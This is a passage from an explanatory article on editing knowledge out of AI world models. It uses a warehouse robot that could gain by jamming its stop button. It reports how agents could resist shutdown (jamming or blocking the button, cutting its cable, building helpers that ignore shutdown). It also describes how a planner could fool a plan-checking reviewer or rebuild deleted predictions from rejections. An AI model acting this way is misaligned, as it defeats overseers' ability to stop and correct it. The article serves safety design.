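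Some agents adapt badly even with plenty of new data. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly when only part of their environment changed. This can happen because the agent keeps replaying old experience. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 adapted when it discarded old samples close to new ones.

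*Changepoint-Aware World Models* measured the effect in a simulated walking task where gravity doubled. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, an agent that kept its old experience had an average score of 256, while one that discarded most of it averaged 459.

In those experiments, old experience slowed learning because it no longer matched the world. After an edit, old experience speeds up relearning of what was removed. The stored records still show that jamming the button works, so replaying them restores the deleted prediction even if the robot never touches the button again. Designers would have to remove those records or rewrite them to match the edit. Rewriting them might also slow relearning from new observations.

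Some agents also check their own models for faults. The detector in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* flagged a doubling of gravity within 200 to 1,000 frames. But it responds to a sustained rise in prediction error, and gravity affects every step. A false prediction about one rare action would hardly change the average error, so this kind of detector would probably miss it.

### When to repeat the edit

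Designers who freeze the planning model need to edit it only once. If the model keeps learning, how often they need to edit it again depends on how much evidence against the edit it receives and how much the prediction must change to alter the plan.

With the warehouse robot's scores (8 points for moving boxes, 9 for a jam that works and 7 for one that fails), jamming becomes the better plan once the model gives it more than a 50% chance of working. Suppose the designers set this chance to zero, but dust sometimes jams the button and the robot sees the result. If each such event moves the prediction 5% of the remaining distance towards certainty, the predicted chance after n events is

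1 − 0.95ⁿ

This passes 50% at the fourteenth event. The designers would have to restore the edit before then, and sooner if the robot replays each event several times. With a higher reward for uninterrupted work, fewer events would be enough.

It is safer to repeat the edit after every update, before the planner uses the model again. Designers who can keep every relevant transition out of the data, as Onoda and colleagues did, may not need to repeat it, although the model could still infer the removed fact from hints.

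Limiting how far ahead the planner searches also helps. If each link in a chain has a 0.8 probability of success, a chain of three links succeeds 51% of the time and a chain of ten only 11%. A planner that searches three steps ahead won't reach the end of the longer chain. But it plans again after every action, so if it reaches the seventh link for some other reason, the harmful outcome is only three steps away and within its search. An agent that keeps written notes can also get around the limit by saving a conclusion and starting its next search from there.

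Deletion is therefore most likely to last when few routes lead back to the fact, no fresh data reveal it and the planner searches only a short way. The prospects differ between kinds of knowledge:

| Deleted knowledge | Routes from what remains | Fresh evidence | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem or algorithm | Many | Not needed | Poor if the agent reasons well |
| A measured value in virology | Few, if related results are also gone | None for a travel agent, but plenty for a laboratory agent | Good for the travel agent |
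| How people respond to pressure | Many | Daily, for an office agent | Poor |
| That jamming the stop button works | Several, which meet at the effect of a press | Only from accidents, exploration or old records | Good if the designers freeze the model or keep repeating the edit |

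## What an edited model costs the planner

An edit that works and lasts leaves the planner searching a model that is deliberately wrong in one place. As a result, the planner may choose worse actions or cause harm that it would have predicted with an accurate model.

### How errors add up over a plan

A small error in each prediction can become a large error in the predicted value of a plan. The standard bound on this *compounding error* is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state as

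|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V is the total discounted reward a policy earns from some starting state, and V̂ is the total the model predicts. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the model's largest error about the reward for one step. ε_T is its largest error about the next state, where the error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state.

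Suppose a model predicts every reward correctly but moves 1% of the probability to the wrong next state at each step. One state's probability is then 0.01 too high and another's 0.01 too low, so ε_T is 0.02.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Standard bound on the error | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 (used by Dreamer) | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

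The standard bound can exceed the largest possible total because its proof lets the same probability go astray again at every step. Lobel and Parr's tight bound corrects this:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

An error this large is possible. For example, a machine may receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model predicts a 1% chance per step that it breaks down for good. A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the one the planner picks.

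An edit introduces an error that is large but confined to a few situations. In the warehouse, the edit raises the predicted chance of a midday stop after a jam from 0 to 0.4, so ε_T is 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the tight bound then allows an error of 7.8 out of 10. But a robot that never jams the button never encounters the false prediction. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use an exact formula that takes this into account:

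J − Ĵ = E[b]/(1 − γ)

J is the policy's real value and Ĵ is its predicted value. b is the model's error at a single step, including its error about the value of what follows. E averages b over the situations the policy visits, giving less weight to later ones. If the edit causes an error of 0.5 in 1% of those situations and γ is 0.9, the prediction for the whole plan is off by 0.05. If it affects 40% of them, the prediction is off by 2. The formula leaves out the better plans that the planner no longer chooses, such as the one worth an extra point that the warehouse designers decided to give up.

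Edits also tend to disturb neighbouring predictions, and small errors there can grow with each predicted step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the error after H steps as roughly εL^H/(L − 1), where ε is the error added at each step and L is the factor by which each step multiplies existing errors. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), a layer that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range consistently prevented errors from exploding, which they did in 16 of 18 set-ups without it.

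He and Zhang measured how much some real edits hurt performance. They trained actors in Walker2d models from which different methods had removed a false reward of about 97 points. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| World model | False reward remaining | Actor's score in ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the fault | −0.3 | 40.1 |
| Before the edit | 97.2 | 35.9 |
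| ADE | −0.1 | 36.5 |
| Five more passes through ordinary data | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| Null-space method | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| NPO | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The null-space method removed nearly all of the false reward, but the actor's score fell by about two thirds. Each average comes from three runs that varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an edit can remove the unwanted prediction while making the model much less useful for control.

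### False opportunities

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it favours plans that the model overrates. If 100 plans are each worth 5 points and the model's estimates are typically off by about 1 point in either direction, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 7.5. Researchers call a planner's use of such errors *model exploitation*. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares it to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that an image classifier mislabels them.

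In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to move a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. A planner trained in that model learned to rely on such grasps, and a better search would not have helped. The researchers recorded the planner's failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83% to 89% with one type of world model and from 67% to 85% with another.

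If an edit deletes the knowledge that a shelf collapses under a heavy load, the model may wrongly predict that the robot can stack everything there and finish early. To fix this, designers would have to retrain the original model on the failures and edit a fresh copy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, even if all of them are close to the best. Such reversals may be trivial. In an example from *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a tiny error makes the worse of two almost equal actions look better, and the planner loses almost nothing by choosing it.

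To rule out larger reversals, the agent has to plan over a limited horizon:

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model gives to wrong next states, and ε is the largest reversal that the designers will accept. H is the largest safe value of 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead the agent effectively plans. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1 point, H is 11 steps. The warehouse edit has a δ of 0.4, which reduces H to 2.6 steps, far shorter than a ten-hour day.

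This definition counts the intended result of an edit as exploitation. Jamming the button actually earns 9 points and moving boxes earns 8, but the edited model predicts 7 for jamming the button and 8 for moving boxes. The designers want this reversed ranking, but the formula does not distinguish it from an accidental reversal, so it gives them little assurance about the rest of the model.

Planners exploit model errors to varying degrees. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their scores by about 2 points, partly because their value estimates were optimistic by design. Combining gradients with random sampling led to no more overestimation than sampling alone. Ariq and Ahmad trained existing policies further inside a fixed model, which lowered the policies'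 real scores by an average of 22 points in one task and 29 in the other. The predicted scores did not rise on average, so the policies got worse without finding plans whose scores the model overestimated.

### Pong with a badly modelled ball

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* suggests what can happen when a model lacks something the whole task depends on. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn with world models. They then froze each agent's finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own training method. In the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21, DreamerV3's original policy scored −5.5 and the new one scored −20.9.

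The frozen models made visible mistakes. The ball disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off a paddle. Lu and colleagues suspected that the models had received too little training signal about the ball. If a ball covers 4 of an image's 4,096 pixels, for instance, a model can leave it out and still get 99.9% of the image right.

As a remedy, they added a penalty for errors in the part of the image that contains the ball. To test it, they trained new world models on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with and without the penalty, and then trained a standard learner on the images that each model generated. This procedure differed from the first comparison, so only scores within each pair of columns are comparable.

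| World model | Original agent | New policy in its frozen model | Remedy test: no ball penalty | Remedy test: ball penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The penalty raised DreamerV3's score by 5.8 points and those of three other models by 9 to 12. STORM did not improve, probably because its main fault was in predicting the effects of the player's actions. Even the best score was far from 21, so poor modelling of the ball explains only part of the problem.

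Nobody deliberately removed the ball from these models, so the study provides evidence about missing concepts and only indirectly about editing. An editor would also try to keep everything except the chosen concept, while these models had several faults at once. Still, the ball matters in nearly every frame of Pong, and by Ariq and Ahmad's formula the most harmful errors are those a policy encounters constantly.

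A sound edit requires training a new policy inside the edited model. When Lu and colleagues trained new policies inside unedited models, performance collapsed. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 22 to 26 of 26 Atari games, depending on the type of model, though each result comes from a single training run.

One explanation is that the original agents never needed a reliable simulator, because the model kept learning from the situations their current policy reached. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not. Designers may therefore need to keep collecting real experience, updating the original model and editing a new copy, instead of training a policy once in a frozen model. Learned models can support excellent play under other conditions; *Memento 3* (2026) lists a Pong score of 20.8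 for EfficientZero V2, which searches a learned model.

### Harm through ignorance

Editing a gap into a world model adds mispredictions on purpose, which can also make an agent dangerous. Holtman notes the well-known risk that an AI agent will mispredict the results of its own actions and cause a disaster.

A penalty for hurting people affects a planner's choices only if its model can predict when people will get hurt. Suppose a robot gains 0.1 points each time it crosses an aisle at full speed, but injures someone in one of every thousand such crossings. The designers set a penalty of 1,000 points for an injury. With an accurate model, the planner calculates an average penalty of 1 point per crossing and slows the robot down. If the designers have deleted people from the model, it predicts no injuries, so the planner calculates no penalty and the robot crosses at full speed.

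Deleting only knowledge of psychology would leave the robot able to avoid collisions, but an office agent could still do harm. As with virology, the harmful and protective uses depend on the same facts. An agent that knows tired managers overlook details can exploit them, but it can also save an important warning for the morning. Without that knowledge, it might mislead a manager by accident.

An agent that knows nothing about its off switch has no reason to attack or protect it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Not knowing about the switch doesn't make an agent corrigible in this sense. If the shortest route across a warehouse runs over the cable that connects the stop button, a robot whose model contains no cable would take that route and cut it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL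 Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about a system that is indifferent to being shut down. Such a system may take the button's parts or computing resources if they are even slightly useful for something else.

### Keeping the object and narrowing the task

One option is to delete only the effect that gives the agent a bad incentive and keep the object in the model, as Holtman does with the stop button.

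Including the cable in the model does not by itself protect it. Suppose the robot expects 10 points from a day's work on the normal route and 10.1 on a shorter route over the cable. The planner takes the shorter route even if the model predicts that the cable will break, because the break doesn't affect the score. But designers can add a penalty for damage. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests explicit rules in the reward function against harming the button's physical parts. A penalty of 0.5 would lower the shorter route's score to 9.6. If the model contained no cable, the penalty would never affect a plan.

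The edit also leaves indirect incentives in place. In Holtman's example, an agent blocks the button to make its threats work. According to *Human Control* (2023), agents that are indifferent to shutdown don't prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build helpers that ignore one. The paper's proof that indifference can still benefit the user assumes, among other things, that caution has no downside for the agent. This assumption fails for a robot that has to give up some working time to keep the fire exit clear.

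Keeping the object and deleting the effect is also harder when the object is a person. Designers would have to decide which effects to remove, and nearly everything an office agent does involves people's responses to messages.

Another reply is to use the agent only where the gap doesn't matter, as when an agent that books travel doesn't know virology. Designers can test this by planning the same tasks with the original and edited models and comparing what happens when the plans are carried out. But the test covers only the tasks they try. For example, a warehouse robot with no model of people might do well for months in an aisle that staff rarely enter.

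### Checking plans with the unedited model

Designers can also keep the original model to review plans. The planner searches the edited copy and proposes a plan. The original model predicts what the plan would really do, and a separate program rejects the plan if the prediction includes an injured person or a broken stop button. The program has to check for harm instead of reward, because the original model still gives jamming the button the highest score.

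The main advantage is that the planner doesn't search for plans that fool the reviewer. If the review misses 1% of harmful plans, and the planner accidentally proposes a harmful plan 1% of the time, about one approved plan in 10,000 is harmful. A planner that could predict the reviewer's mistakes might search for harmful plans that would pass.

There is some evidence that learned models work better for judging plans than for guiding a search. Ariq and Ahmad used world models to rank 45 finished policies in each of two simulated tasks. The rankings agreed with the real ones at 0.96 for a running robot and 0.80 for a walking robot, where 1 is perfect agreement. *CriticJEPA* reports that changing how an agent generates and judges plans improved its control without any change to the learned model.

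But when the reviewer is used to pick the best of many plans, a search can exploit it again. Ariq and Ahmad measured how far the policy the model ranked highest fell short of the best policy. For the walking robot, the average shortfall rose from 0.047 on their scale with 8 policies to choose from to 0.083 with 32. For the running robot, the shortfall shrank as the number of policies grew.

The review also brings the deleted knowledge back into the system. How well the designers keep it out of the search depends on what the reviewer reports. If the reviewer scores a thousand plans and the agent carries out the one with the highest score, the agent is in effect searching the original model. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects plans reveals much less, but 20 such answers can still be enough to identify one plan among a million. A planner that learns from rejections could gradually rebuild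 the prediction that the designers deleted.

Designers could hide the rejections from the planner. But in a story Soares invented, an AI misjudges its laboratory because its developers hid its discarded lists. It seems safer to allow only one or two proposals and then pass the task to a person.

A reviewer that is identical to the planning model apart from the edit shares its other faults. If both predict that a missed grasp picks up the cube, the reviewer will approve a plan that relies on that grasp. A separately trained reviewer would be less likely to make the same mistake. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) offers a check that needs no second world model. The check infers which actions should have produced the predicted states and compares them with the planned actions. A mismatch suggests that the plan relies on an error in the model. The check wouldn't reveal that a plan injures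 someone whom the designers had deleted from the model, because the edited model's predictions could still be consistent with the planned actions.

The program that applies the rules also has to recognise when the reviewer's prediction includes an injury. That is feasible if the model predicts in words or lists physical objects, but difficult if it outputs thousands of unlabelled numbers, as Byrnes expects future systems to do.

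Whether the review is worth its risks depends on what the designers deleted. An accurate model of a stop button does little harm in a reviewer that can't act, and the information isn't secret. A reviewer with a model of how to make a pathogen would be a target for theft. An agent that books travel can do without such a reviewer, but an agent in a vaccine laboratory probably can't, because a model without virology would not predict that a plan could release a dangerous virus.
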